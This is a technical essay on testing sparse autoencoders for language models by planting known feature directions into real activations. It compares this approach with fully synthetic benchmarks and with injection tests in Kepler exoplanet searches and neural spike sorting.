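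Planted features should expose the frozen parts much more clearly. A frozen decoder can match a planted direction only by chance. For these SAEs, with 73,728 latents and 2,304 dimensions, the formula gives a best cosine of about 0.10. With a frozen encoder, the latents' firing should instead fail to match the planted feature's. In the running example, the best of 3,072 random encoder rows would have a cosine of about 0.13 with the planted direction. When the planted feature fires at strength 5, that latent's input would shift by only 0.6 standard deviations in an evenly spread background, compared with 4.9 for a latent that reads along the planted direction.

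The decoder kept near its start is a harder test of the scoring. If a direction starts with a cosine of a with the planted one, it can rotate towards it until their cosine is

0.8a + 0.6√(1 − a²)

The limit is 0.68 when a = 0.10, and 0.70 in the running example, where a is about 0.13. A latent could therefore stay within 37° of a random starting point and still reach the 0.7 cut-off that Delisle and Tan used to compare runs. A cut-off of 0.9 would rule this out.

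Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines with the same data and settings as any new SAE design, using several seeds where possible, and comparing each measure separately. A hybrid test can do the same, with direction and firing as two of the measures.

### Missed features and false discoveries

Suppose an SAE with 3,072 latents recovers all 100 planted features with one latent each, leaving 2,972 latents unmatched. In a fully synthetic test, where every feature is known, these would be duplicates, mixtures or other errors. In a hybrid test, any of them may represent a natural feature of the language model. A hybrid test can therefore measure how many planted features an SAE finds, but not how many of its latents are false.

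The clean copy shows how often a latent matches a planted direction by accident, but not whether the latent corresponds to anything in the model. Two SAEs could recover the same 90 planted features and get identical recovery scores, even if one filled the rest of its dictionary with natural features and the other with meaningless mixtures.

Statistical methods can limit false discoveries among latents, but only for a more specific claim, such as that a latent helps predict a given label. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) examined the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M on film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method creates a knockoff of each latent, an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations but no additional information about the labels, and fits a classifier to the latents and knockoffs together. The knockoffs that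 outperform their originals are used to estimate how often a latent would appear useful by chance. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, the method selected 129 latents.

The test checks only whether a latent helps to predict sentiment, so it doesn't show that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar describes them. A latent for French text could represent a real feature and still be useless for predicting the sentiment of English reviews. The guarantee also relies on modelling the latents with a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for activations that are often exactly zero.

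### How astronomers measured false alarms

The Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars over four years, and astronomers searched the records for transits, the small regular dips when a planet crosses in front of its star. They tested the search by adding artificial transits to real data. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (2015) gave the first empirical measurement of how well the Kepler software detected these periodic signals.

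For the final Kepler catalogue, Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017) added artificial transits to the data of 146,294 stars (*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*). The simulated planets ranged in size from those the software always missed to those it always found. This gave the search's completeness, which is the share of real transits it would detect. Completeness corresponds to recovery in a hybrid test.

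Completeness by itself is easy to maximise. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII* (2015) notes that an automatic vetting program could pass every artificial transit simply by accepting every signal, and would then be useless. Thompson and colleagues therefore also measured reliability, the share of planet candidates that are not caused by noise from the star or the instrument. Artificial transits can't provide this number, so they made two kinds of data in which any detection should be false:

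- They inverted the brightness records, which turned real dips into bumps. Some noise looks much the same upside down and still produced false dips.
- They scrambled the order of the observations in blocks of one year, which broke up the regular timing of real transits but kept many of the instrument's yearly patterns.

Completeness and reliability can differ widely, so both matter. For weak signals with orbital periods of 200–500 days around Sun-like stars, the vetting passed 76.7% of the artificial planets (its completeness), but the resulting catalogue was only 50.5% reliable, so about half of those candidates were probably noise.

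Neither substitute was perfect. The inverted data produced only about 60% as many detections as the real data, partly because some noise is not symmetric. The inverted data reproduced a spike of false signals with periods near one year better than the scrambled data did, but the scrambled data better reproduced the general excess of long-period signals.

*Exoplanet transit search at the detection limit* (2026) searched the inverted records of 5,000 stars twice, with and without an artificial planet, and compared the detection rate with the false-alarm rate at each threshold. In a hybrid test, the experimenter can similarly vary the cosine cut-off and plot the share of planted features found in the planted SAE against the share matched in the clean one.

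The Kepler experiments also suggest how to divide a limited number of tests. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) describes one experiment with a single artificial signal in each of many stars and another with thousands of signals in each of a few. The first measured only average recovery across all the stars, while the second showed which kinds of noise made signals harder to recover, but for a small sample. Similarly, an experimenter could plant many directions at one strength, then study a few of them at many rates and strengths.

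The estimate of reliability is much harder to transfer. Inversion works for Kepler because a planet can only make a star dimmer, but an SAE can learn a direction and its opposite equally well, so multiplying all the activations by −1 would only reverse the features. Scrambling the order of the tokens would change nothing, because an SAE processes each activation separately. The clean copy wouldn't work either, because it still contains all the natural features.

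If an experimenter generates normally distributed activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, the data will contain no sparse features, so every latent an SAE learns from it will be false. The number of these latents is not an estimate of how many false latents the SAE would learn from real activations. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and many of those it uses on the artificial data might have represented real features if it had been trained on real activations.

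*An Independent Search for Small Long-period Planets in Kepler Data I* (2025) ran the same search on real and scrambled records of about 150,000 stars and attributed the excess of high scores in the real data to real signals. As the paper states, this assumes that the scrambled data fairly represent the absence of a signal. Any such control relies on the same assumption, but nobody knows how to produce language-model activation data that satisfy it. Astronomers can also check some candidates independently, for instance by measuring how a planet's gravity moves its star.

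### Known neurons in real recordings

Neuroscience has a closer parallel to the hybrid test. An electrode in the brain picks up brief voltage pulses, or spikes, from many neurons at once, and spike sorting means working out which spikes came from the same neuron. As with SAE features, the number of sources is unknown and their signals overlap.

The best check is to record one neuron separately at the same time, but this is difficult and usually gives the correct answer for only one neuron per recording. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* compares these paired recordings with full simulations and with hybrid recordings, in which researchers add known spikes to real data. Simulations and hybrid recordings can contain 10 to 100 times as many known neurons. Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines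 for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, chose hybrid recordings for their benchmark because simulations often miss the complexity of real data. They found that the sorting program Kilosort4 outperformed the older Kilosort2.5, and that compressing recordings to a seventh of their size made little difference.

In *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*, the program's developers made their own hybrid data. They ran Kilosort4 on real recordings, averaged the spike shapes of neurons it had separated cleanly, and added 100 of these average shapes back at a different position on the electrode array. The added spikes occurred at random intervals averaging about half a second, and their rate rose and fell with the firing rate of the surrounding tissue. This variation resembles the text-linked firing described in the previous section.

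The choice of spike shapes is circular because the test excludes neurons that Kilosort4 misses. Planting directions from an existing SAE has the same problem. Moving each spike shape along the array at least gives it a new background while keeping it realistic. Activation space has no obvious equivalent, since rotating a feature's direction also changes its relation to every other feature.

Hybrid recordings have the same limitation as hybrid activations. When a spike-sorting program reports a neuron that matches none of the added ones, it may have made an error or found a real neuron in the tissue. Researchers can use the added spikes to rank programs by how many known neurons they recover, but not to determine how many of the other reported neurons exist.

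## What real background activations add to fully synthetic tests

Unlike a fully synthetic test, a hybrid test cannot count false latents. This loss is worth accepting only if real activations have properties that synthetic generators leave out and that change the results. Two fully synthetic studies from 2026 make it possible to judge whether they do.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, which is roughly the overlap they calculate for a billion features in a model as wide as Gemma-2-2B. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A child feature can fire only when its parent does, siblings never fire together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The base firing rates range from 0.05% to 40%, and the average activation contains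 34 active features.

The experiments covered five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five seeds per setting. Training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100, so a researcher can do many runs. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with an average F1 that peaked at about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations well but had poor latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed nearly equally. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision.

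Linear probes trained on the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, with a threshold tuned for each feature. The SAE average instead covers whichever feature each latent matches best. Still, the probes detect the frequent features almost perfectly, so a weak signal cannot explain why an SAE misses one of them.

The matching-pursuit result shows that an SAE's reconstruction score can improve while its recovery of the true features gets worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for the matching-pursuit SAEs, even though their F1 and their match with the true directions got worse.

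This may be because a matching-pursuit SAE reduces its error at every step, whether or not the latent it picks corresponds to a feature that is present. At each step, it picks the direction that best fits whatever remains of the activation and subtracts that direction's contribution. Even if the remainder is random, the closest of 4,096 random directions has a cosine of about 0.13 with it in 768 dimensions, and subtracting its contribution removes 1.7% of the remaining squared length. In 256 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.23 and the reduction is 5.2%.

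The contrast between Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the trees. But when they made firing strengths vary widely, they found that plain L1 SAEs matched the true directions best, and could not explain why. Nobody knows how widely the firing strengths of natural features vary, so it is unclear which of these results to expect in a language model.

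### The experiment in "Sanity Checks"

Korznikov and colleagues used a simpler generator and made recovery easier for the SAEs by matching their width and sparsity to the data. The data have 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample, and each SAE has 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. A feature counts as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

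When all features fired equally often, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE found three out of 3,200. The fourth design, the TopK SAE, found 99.9%, even though it always allows exactly 20 active features per sample and the true number varies with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the fixed limit leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to settle on. With unequal firing rates, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

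Korznikov and colleagues state as a limitation that their features fire independently. They argue that a more realistic setting could only be harder, since most designs fail in this one. That is doubtful, because their features are unusually crowded. In their 100-dimensional data, a typical feature has a cosine of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, more than twice the figure for SynthSAEBench. A real model with thousands of dimensions might be easier in this respect, though harder in others.

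### Why the recovery rates are not comparable

The studies that produced the 0.88 and 7–9% figures differ in nearly every respect that affects the score, so the figures can't be treated as two estimates of how well SAEs work. Shi and colleagues make the same point about recovery percentages from these two generators.

| | SynthSAEBench | "Sanity Checks", unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 21 | 32 |
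| Latents per feature | 0.25 | 1 |
| Dependence between features | correlations and family trees | none |
| Lowest firing rate | 0.05% | 0.0003% |
| Score | average F1 over latents | share of features with a close latent |

An SAE's score can depend on whether it is calculated over the SAE's latents or over the true features. If an SAE's 4,096 latents perfectly reproduce 4,096 of the 16,384 features in SynthSAEBench, its average F1 across latents is 1, but it has recovered only 25% of the features. Firing rates also matter, and half the features in "Sanity Checks" fire less often than the lowest base rate in SynthSAEBench.

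The two groups' results also differ when they use the same generator. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured the average cosine between true features and their nearest latents. TopK scored highest, with 0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at an L0 of 100. Matryoshka, the best design in the original study, scored lowest, with 0.31 and 0.38.

Several differences could account for this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, they scored one-to-one matches, and they changed the Matryoshka training to reduce dead latents. The widths probably differed too. A latent that points equally towards four features at right angles to one another has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so 4,096 latents could give 16,384 features an average cosine of only about 0.5. An average of 0.83 requires either a much wider SAE or an average taken over latents instead of features.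 An experimenter therefore has to fix the width, the training recipe and the score before testing whether a ranking also holds in real activations.

### What the generators leave out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list the main gaps in their own synthetic data. Their features are all linear, the correlations and trees are simplified, and the geometry has no structure beyond random overlap. They do not know how many features or how much correlation would be realistic. Their greatest concern is "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to put into a generator.

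Fully synthetic tests are known to omit massive activations, which have a large effect. The most frequent SynthSAEBench feature is calculated to contribute less than 1% of the variance, whereas Delisle and Tan found 70–99.9% of the variance along one direction in real models. If one token in 128 has an activation 100 times as long as the others, it accounts for 98.7% of the total squared length. It also accounts for about that share of the loss at the start of training, when the SAE has reconstructed nothing.

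The dominant direction affects some SAE designs more than others. Suppose a token has a component of 10 along (1, 0). One latent with that direction can reconstruct it at strength 10. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reconstruct it exactly, at strength 8.33 each, because their vertical parts cancel. If a TopK SAE has room for a second active latent, both solutions give it the same loss. An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its total activity is 10 instead of 16.7.

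Delisle and Tan looked for this effect in the 50 latents that matter most to each language model's predictions. The table gives the percentage of these latents that recurred in another training run.

| Model | Variance in dominant direction | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 95 |

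The designs are fairly close in Gemma-2-9B, but L1 does much better in the other two models. These results measure recurrence rather than recovery, but they are the clearest evidence that a property of the background that neither generator has can change how designs compare.

Explained variance would barely drop if a method missed the planted features in such data. In Delisle and Tan's Qwen-2.5-7B activations, planted features that made up 5% of the variance outside the dominant direction would account for only 0.006% of the total variance.

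How much this matters depends on preprocessing. For several released collections of SAEs, Delisle and Tan divided the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction by the share left unexplained overall. The median ratio was close to 1 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. In the Qwen Scope layers they tested, removing about 0.8% of activations, the longest ones, as the SAEs' developers had done in training, lowered the ratio to about 1.03. A hybrid test should therefore use the same filtering and rescaling as the SAEs being studied. Otherwise it could exaggerate a problem that the SAEs' developers have already dealt with.

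Outlier dimensions are a separate phenomenon. These coordinates are large and nearly constant on every token, so they shift the average activation instead of adding variance on a few tokens. Simon and colleagues measured the size of the shift, γ, in 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models. Its rank correlation with the share of latents dead at the start of training was 0.82 for latents whose input is always negative and 0.89 for latents that never reach the top k. For the TopK case they derive the approximation

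Φ(t − 4.26/γ)

where t is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability k/m, and m is the number of latents. In the running example, with 64 active latents out of 3,072, t is 2.04. At γ = 3, about 73% of latents would never reach the top k, while only 8% would have permanently negative inputs.

Most latents that miss the top k revive as the selected latents shrink, within about 200,000 steps in a simulation at γ = 20. Latents with negative inputs can't revive until the SAE's constant vector learns the average activation. At γ of 30 or more, the vector had moved only 50–70% of the way there after two million steps. This delay can ruin recovery even when the features are perfectly linear. On generated data with γ = 40, the average cosine between latents and true features was 0.38, compared with 0.97 when the SAE started from the correct average.

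SynthSAEBench does not test for this failure, since its base rates and strengths imply a γ of only about 0.2. The omission may not matter much for language models, because Simon and colleagues found low γ in GPT-2 and Pythia. Outlier dimensions are therefore a weaker argument for real backgrounds than massive activations are.

### Sums of latents in GPT-2

A generator that uses directions from a real model can still miss properties of real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* moved a real activation near the input of GPT-2 towards a target in 100 steps and recorded the step at which the final-layer activation changed fastest. This happened at step 41 on average for real targets and at step 52 for random draws with the same mean and covariance.

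They then built targets from SAE latents. The table gives the distance between each target's distribution of steps and the distribution for real targets, where 0 means identical. The values come from a second set of runs, so they differ slightly from those given earlier. The right-hand column gives the results when the step size is adjusted so that every path reaches its target at step 100.

| Target | Fixed step size | Step size adjusted for distance |
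|---|---|---|
| Random draw with real mean and covariance | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Randomly chosen latents | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Latents with matched firing rates | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents with matched firing rates and angles | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, matched angles do better partly because their targets are closer to the starting point. After the adjustment, the plain mixture of random latents does slightly better than the elaborate one. The experiment therefore shows that none of these mixtures behaves like a real activation, but not which missing property is responsible. The mixtures also have weaker activation plateaus, which are regions where small changes have little effect on the model.

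The study covers one layer of one small model, and only the last token of ten-token prompts. It also measures how GPT-2 responds, and a difference that affects GPT-2 might not affect dictionary learning in an SAE. A background of recorded activations keeps whatever structure synthetic activations lack, so the test does not depend on knowing whether that structure affects the SAE.

### Does a ranking survive a real background?

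TopK SAEs are the obvious first case for a hybrid test. They recover features almost perfectly on generated data, but Korznikov and colleagues found that on real activations, partly frozen TopK SAEs scored close to fully trained ones. They conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data. But they used the same indirect measures that their paper shows to be unreliable, so TopK might still recover more true features than the other designs, even if its scores don't reflect this. Planted features would settle at least part of this question, because the experimenter can score their recovery directly.

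A useful experiment would add the same planted features, with the same labels, to four backgrounds:

| Background | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Generated sparse features | known features, with variance spread evenly |
| Normal draws with the real mean and covariance | the real offset and uneven variance, but no sparse features |
| Recorded activations without the dominant direction | natural features and their dependence on each other |
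| Recorded activations | all of the above structure, including massive activations |

If the ranking of the designs changes between the generated features and the normal draws, the cause could be uneven variance or the loss of competing sparse features. A change between the normal draws and the filtered recordings would point to structure that the covariance does not capture. A change in the last step would point to massive activations.

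The experimenter should adjust the planted strengths so that the best linear reader has the same signal-to-noise ratio in every background. Otherwise recovery could change simply because the plants have become easier or harder to read. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison at several L0 values, since the ranking of designs may change with L0.

Detecting a small difference between designs takes several sets of planted features. If one design recovers 60% of 100 planted features and another recovers 50%, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points, treating the results as independent. With five sets of 100, it falls to about 3 points, which is small enough to detect the 10-point gap. Variation between training runs would add to the standard error, so each set should have its own seeds.

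### Do dominant components hide weak features?

Delisle and Tan's measurements suggest that a dominant component could directly crowd out a planted feature in two ways. First, on tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in three of their models were used to reconstruct the component's direction, leaving almost none for anything else. If only one token in 128 is affected, however, a feature planted on random tokens would lose at most 0.8% of its firings. Second, the component permanently takes up some latents, but only about 1% of the dictionary.

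These effects look too small to hide a feature. But when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, the SAE's error on everything else fell by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, though the improvement was below 5% in every other model they tested. In GPT-2, about 84% of the improvement came from ordinary tokens. They attribute the improvement to freed capacity. This doesn't show that the SAEs found more features, since they could have reconstructed the same mixtures more accurately.

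A hybrid test can distinguish these possibilities by planting features at strengths such as 3, 4, 5 and 7, then training SAEs with and without the dominant direction. The test compares the strength at which each SAE finds half of the planted features. If removing the direction lowers that strength from 5 to 4, massive activations were preventing the SAE from finding weaker features. If reconstruction improves but the strength stays at 5, the SAE used the extra capacity for something else. Any effect should be largest in a model like Qwen-2.5-7B and small in Gemma-2-9B, so comparing the two could show that the explanation is wrong.

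### Testing automated interpretation

Planted features could also help check the measures that researchers use when they don't know the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits six such measures from SAEBench, the standard collection. Part of the audit tests whether each measure ranks 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench in order of their true quality.

Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify a property, did reasonably well. Its scores had a rank correlation of up to 0.87 with the match between learned and true directions. On single features with 16 latents, however, nearly every SAE scored close to the maximum, above 0.99, although their true scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

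Two other measures failed. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the latents for one class leaves the classifiers for similar classes intact. At the usual setting, its scores had about zero correlation with true quality. Spurious correlation removal checks whether switching off latents can remove a bias from a classifier. At the usual setting, it ranked an SAE with perfect latents below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, its scores had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

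The audit could not examine automated interpretation in this way because generated vectors do not come from text. In automated interpretation, a language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict where else the latent fires. The scores are repeatable on real SAEs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across five repetitions on one SAE, but this does not show that they measure the right thing.

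A feature planted in real activations and tied to a property of the text would supply both the text and the right answer. In the earlier example, the feature is loosely linked to cooking. If 5% of tokens come from cooking passages, and the planted feature fires on 20% of those tokens and 0.2% of all others, about 84% of its firings are in cooking passages. If the second model is tested on equal numbers of firing and non-firing tokens and predicts a firing whenever the subject is cooking, its accuracy is only about 0.90, even for a latent that matches the planted feature perfectly.

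If half of the latent's firings are errors on random tokens, accuracy drops to about 0.70, as it should. But if the latent never fires falsely and misses half of the tokens it should fire on, accuracy stays at 0.90. The firing examples come from the latent's own activity, so the missed tokens rarely enter the test. Automated interpretation scores should therefore rise with precision but barely depend on recall. An experimenter could check this by comparing the scores of matched latents with their known precision and recall.

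Directions planted at random positions make a good control. No description can predict where they fire, so a latent that recovers one perfectly should score about 0.5. A clearly higher score would reveal a flaw in the procedure, such as drawing firing and non-firing examples from different kinds of text. A score near 0.5 would also show that an SAE can recover a direction exactly and still get a low interpretability score.

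The same method does not make RAVEL testable, the other measure that the audit could not test on generated data. RAVEL edits latents and measures changes in a language model's answers. A feature added to stored activations has no established role in those answers, so there is no correct change to test for.

### From planted features to natural ones

A high recovery rate for planted features does not mean the SAE has recovered a similar share of the model's own features. The planted features have fixed directions and chosen strengths, while natural features may be weaker, rarer, more entangled or not linear at all. Evidence that recovery rates for planted and natural features rise and fall together would make the inference more credible.

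Researchers could look for that evidence first in fully synthetic data. They would treat the 16,384 SynthSAEBench features as the unknown natural ones, plant another 100 features, and train SAEs of many designs. Because the generator supplies every label, they could calculate how well recovery of the planted features predicts recovery of the original ones. With 35 SAEs, as in the audit, a rank correlation above roughly 0.35 would be hard to attribute to chance. A weak correlation even in this setting would be a serious problem for hybrid tests. A strong correlation would be encouraging, but it might not hold in real activations, which have properties that the generator leaves out.

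The closest equivalent on real activations is to test the same SAEs on both recovery of planted directions and sparse probing on ordinary text, then compare the results. The audit found that a version of probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure it tested. Agreement would support both measures, although they could also agree because both favour frequent, easily read features.

A more demanding comparison matches individual features. Researchers would choose natural properties with good labels, use probes to estimate how often and how strongly each one appears, and plant a feature for each with the same firing rate and signal-to-noise ratio. If an SAE found 80 of 100 plants but only 40 of the 100 natural properties, the plants would be too easy in some way that firing rate and signal-to-noise ratio do not capture, although part of the gap could come from the labels. According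 to the audit, a concept like "the letter L" may combine separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter, and an SAE that found both would still have no single latent that matches the label.

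## How planted features differ from features the model learned

A language model's weights write its features into the residual stream in response to the text, later weights read them, and training adjusts both. Nothing in the model writes or reads a planted feature, and training never arranged other features to make room for it. A planted feature is also perfectly linear, usually fires without regard to the text, and increases the activation's norm. Most of these differences make it easier to find than a natural feature with the same firing rate and strength, but at least one may make it harder. Some matter much more when the experimenter adds the feature to a running model than when they add it to stored activations.

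### Nothing writes or reads the feature

An ordinary SAE's loss depends only on the activations it trains on, so two procedures that produce the same vectors lead to the same SAE, whether or not any weight in the language model responds to the planted direction. With stored activations, the lack of model components that write to or read from that direction can therefore affect recovery only by making the vectors less realistic.

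The exception is an SAE whose training objective includes the language model's output. Its loss depends on what the later layers do with the reconstruction, so if those layers don't use the planted feature, leaving it out barely increases the loss. Such an SAE could miss a planted feature that an ordinary SAE would find easily, without failing at its own objective.

The model has no weights that write or read the planted feature, so the feature plays no part in the model's behaviour. An experimenter therefore can't check whether a matching latent controls that behaviour. Planting a concept vector reduces this problem because the model's weights already read such directions, but it makes the labels ambiguous because the model also represents the concept on its own. To give a new feature both kinds of weights, an experimenter has to train the model to have it.

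### Training made no room for it

Training can reduce interference by separating the directions of features that often occur together, but a randomly chosen planted direction overlaps with natural features by chance. In the running example, which has 768 coordinates, a plant of strength 5 shifts the reading along a typical natural direction by about 0.18, and along the most affected of 3,072 latents by about 0.65.

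Interference from the background into the plant may be more serious than the reverse. Suppose training has placed a natural feature at right angles to features that fire with it and supply half of the background's squared length whenever it fires. If the background is evenly spread, the noise along the natural feature's direction has a standard deviation of 0.73, compared with 1.03 for a random plant. A firing of strength 5 then stands out by 6.9 standard deviations instead of 4.9. In this case, a hybrid test with random plants would be too pessimistic about detecting natural features.

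The bias could also go the other way. Natural features with related meanings may have similar directions, which an SAE can easily merge, whereas a randomly chosen planted direction seldom has a close neighbour. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the sign of the net bias is unknown.

An experimenter can reduce the problem if the plant's firing depends on the text. They can draw many candidate directions with about the same background variance over all tokens, then keep those with the least variance on the tokens where the plant will fire. Holding the overall variance fixed avoids simply choosing the low-variance directions that make uniform plants too easy. If the plant fires at random, this selection doesn't help, because the background is the same on average whether or not the plant fires. In either case, the natural features stay where they were, so the problem never disappears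 completely.

### A single straight direction

A planted feature adds the same direction every time it fires. This is the most favourable case for an SAE, because one latent can reproduce the feature without error. Natural features may not lie along a single direction. The days of the week, for example, are arranged around a circle.

The experimenter can plant a circle too. Each firing adds

c (cos θ · d₁ + sin θ · d₂)

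where d₁ and d₂ are at right angles and θ is a random angle. One latent can explain at most a quarter of the squared length that this adds, because it responds to only half of the circle and fits most of that half poorly. Eight evenly spaced latents, with one active at a time, leave about 5% unexplained. Four latents, pointing along d₁, d₂ and their opposites, leave nothing unexplained if two can be active together. No single latent in any of these solutions is the right match, so the score should measure how much of the plane a group of latents covers.

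A milder variant keeps one main direction, d, but varies it each time the feature fires. Each firing adds a vector of length c in the direction √(1 − ε²)d + εu, where u is a new random direction perpendicular to d. At ε = 0.5, a latent pointing along d explains 75% of the added squared length. These designs reduce the bias towards easy recovery, but they can't remove it as long as nobody knows how many natural features are curved or how much their directions vary.

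### Firing without context

A plant with random timing appears in every kind of context, which helps an SAE to separate it from natural features. Linking it loosely to the text reduces this advantage. The other unrealistic part, independence between neighbouring tokens, is easy to remove. If the feature should fire on a share p of tokens in runs that average ℓ tokens, then after each firing token it stops with probability 1/ℓ, and after each silent token it starts with probability

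p / ((1 − p)ℓ)

For p = 1% and ℓ = 10, these probabilities are 10% and about 0.1%. In five million tokens the feature still fires about 50,000 times, but these firings form only 5,000 runs.

An SAE processes each activation separately, so the runs matter mainly because they reduce the variety of backgrounds. That should make little difference to a feature with 5,000 runs. A feature with a firing rate of 0.01% would have only about 50 runs, and an SAE could learn a mixture of the planted direction and whatever those 50 passages have in common.

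### Length and natural range

In the running example, adding a planted feature of strength 7 at right angles to an activation of length 28 increases the length to 28.9, a negligible change of about a sixth of the natural standard deviation. But in the version with 2,000 planted features, about 20 are active at once and the length rises to 42, which is 2.8 standard deviations above average. Planting fewer features nearly removes this excess length.

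It is also possible to keep the length exactly constant by rotating the activation towards the planted direction instead of adding to it:

x = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · u

where u is the part of d at right angles to h, scaled to length 1. A strength of 7 corresponds to a rotation of 14°. The rotation also weakens every natural feature by 3% whenever the plant fires, so with only a few plants per token, plain addition does less damage.

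A plant can also push the activation outside its natural range along d. This can be realistic, because a rare, strong natural feature presumably causes the most extreme readings along its own direction. But if the plant stands out more than natural features do, recovery will be too easy. To compare them, the experimenter can train an SAE on the clean copy and divide each latent's typical strength by the standard deviation of the background along its direction. Choosing planted strengths that give ratios in the same range reduces the bias, although the clean SAE probably misses the natural features that stand out least.

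### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

When an experimenter adds a feature to a running model, the later layers may respond surprisingly weakly. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early activations of GPT-2 small towards random directions, drawn to match the mean and covariance of real activations, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When the rotation started from a random vector with realistic mean and covariance instead of a real activation, the probabilities began to change immediately.

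Error correction may explain this activation plateau. A random disturbance slightly activates a large number of features, and a model that stores features in superposition needs some way to suppress these small false activations. Heimersheim and Mendel also allow that GPT-2 may instead just behave strangely on vectors that never occur in practice.

In the running example, a strength of 7 rotates the activation by 14°, and a 40° rotation would take a strength of about 23. If plateaus there are as wide as in GPT-2, an SAE could easily find a planted direction that has almost no effect on the model's output. The comparison is rough because the running example uses activation lengths from Pythia-160m, not GPT-2.

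In the same experiments, perturbations towards other real activations appeared to leave the plateau sooner than random ones. Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in this result, because the baseline effects that Lee and Heimersheim found might explain much of the difference.

### Do models treat feature directions specially?

A direction can have a large effect for reasons unrelated to features, such as high variance. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) avoid much of this problem by comparing directions with their mixtures. They rotate an activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards one direction until the change near the end of the model crosses a threshold. They repeat this for a second direction, then for mixtures of the two.

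Let s₁ and s₂ be the components of a mixture along the two directions at the point where it crosses the threshold. Each is divided by the amount that direction needs on its own. The researchers fit the exponent p (not the firing rate here) in

s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ = 1

If the model responds only to the overall size of the disturbance, after allowing for its different sensitivity to the two directions, then p = 2 and mixing makes no difference. If it responds specifically to the individual directions, p is greater than 2 and a mixture needs a larger push. For an equal mixture, the required size is

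2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times that of a single direction. The distinction matters for superposition because a response with p = 2 can favour at most as many independent directions as the activation has coordinates, which is too few for all the features.

The table gives the average exponents and the extra push calculated from them. The contrastive directions are concept vectors from matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The MELBO directions come from a search for directions with the largest effect on later layers. The random differences are averages of 30 differences between unrelated real activations.

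| Directions | Exponent p (95% interval) | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| SAE decoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Uniform random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The contrastive result held in five other language models. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0.

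A preference of 3–6% is small, but it may be larger for more accurate directions. In a toy network with known features, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. But a high exponent doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary searches for directions that maximise the exponent, the researchers found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also note that plateaus could have another cause, such as a mechanism that moves unusual activations back towards the curved surface where normal ones lie.

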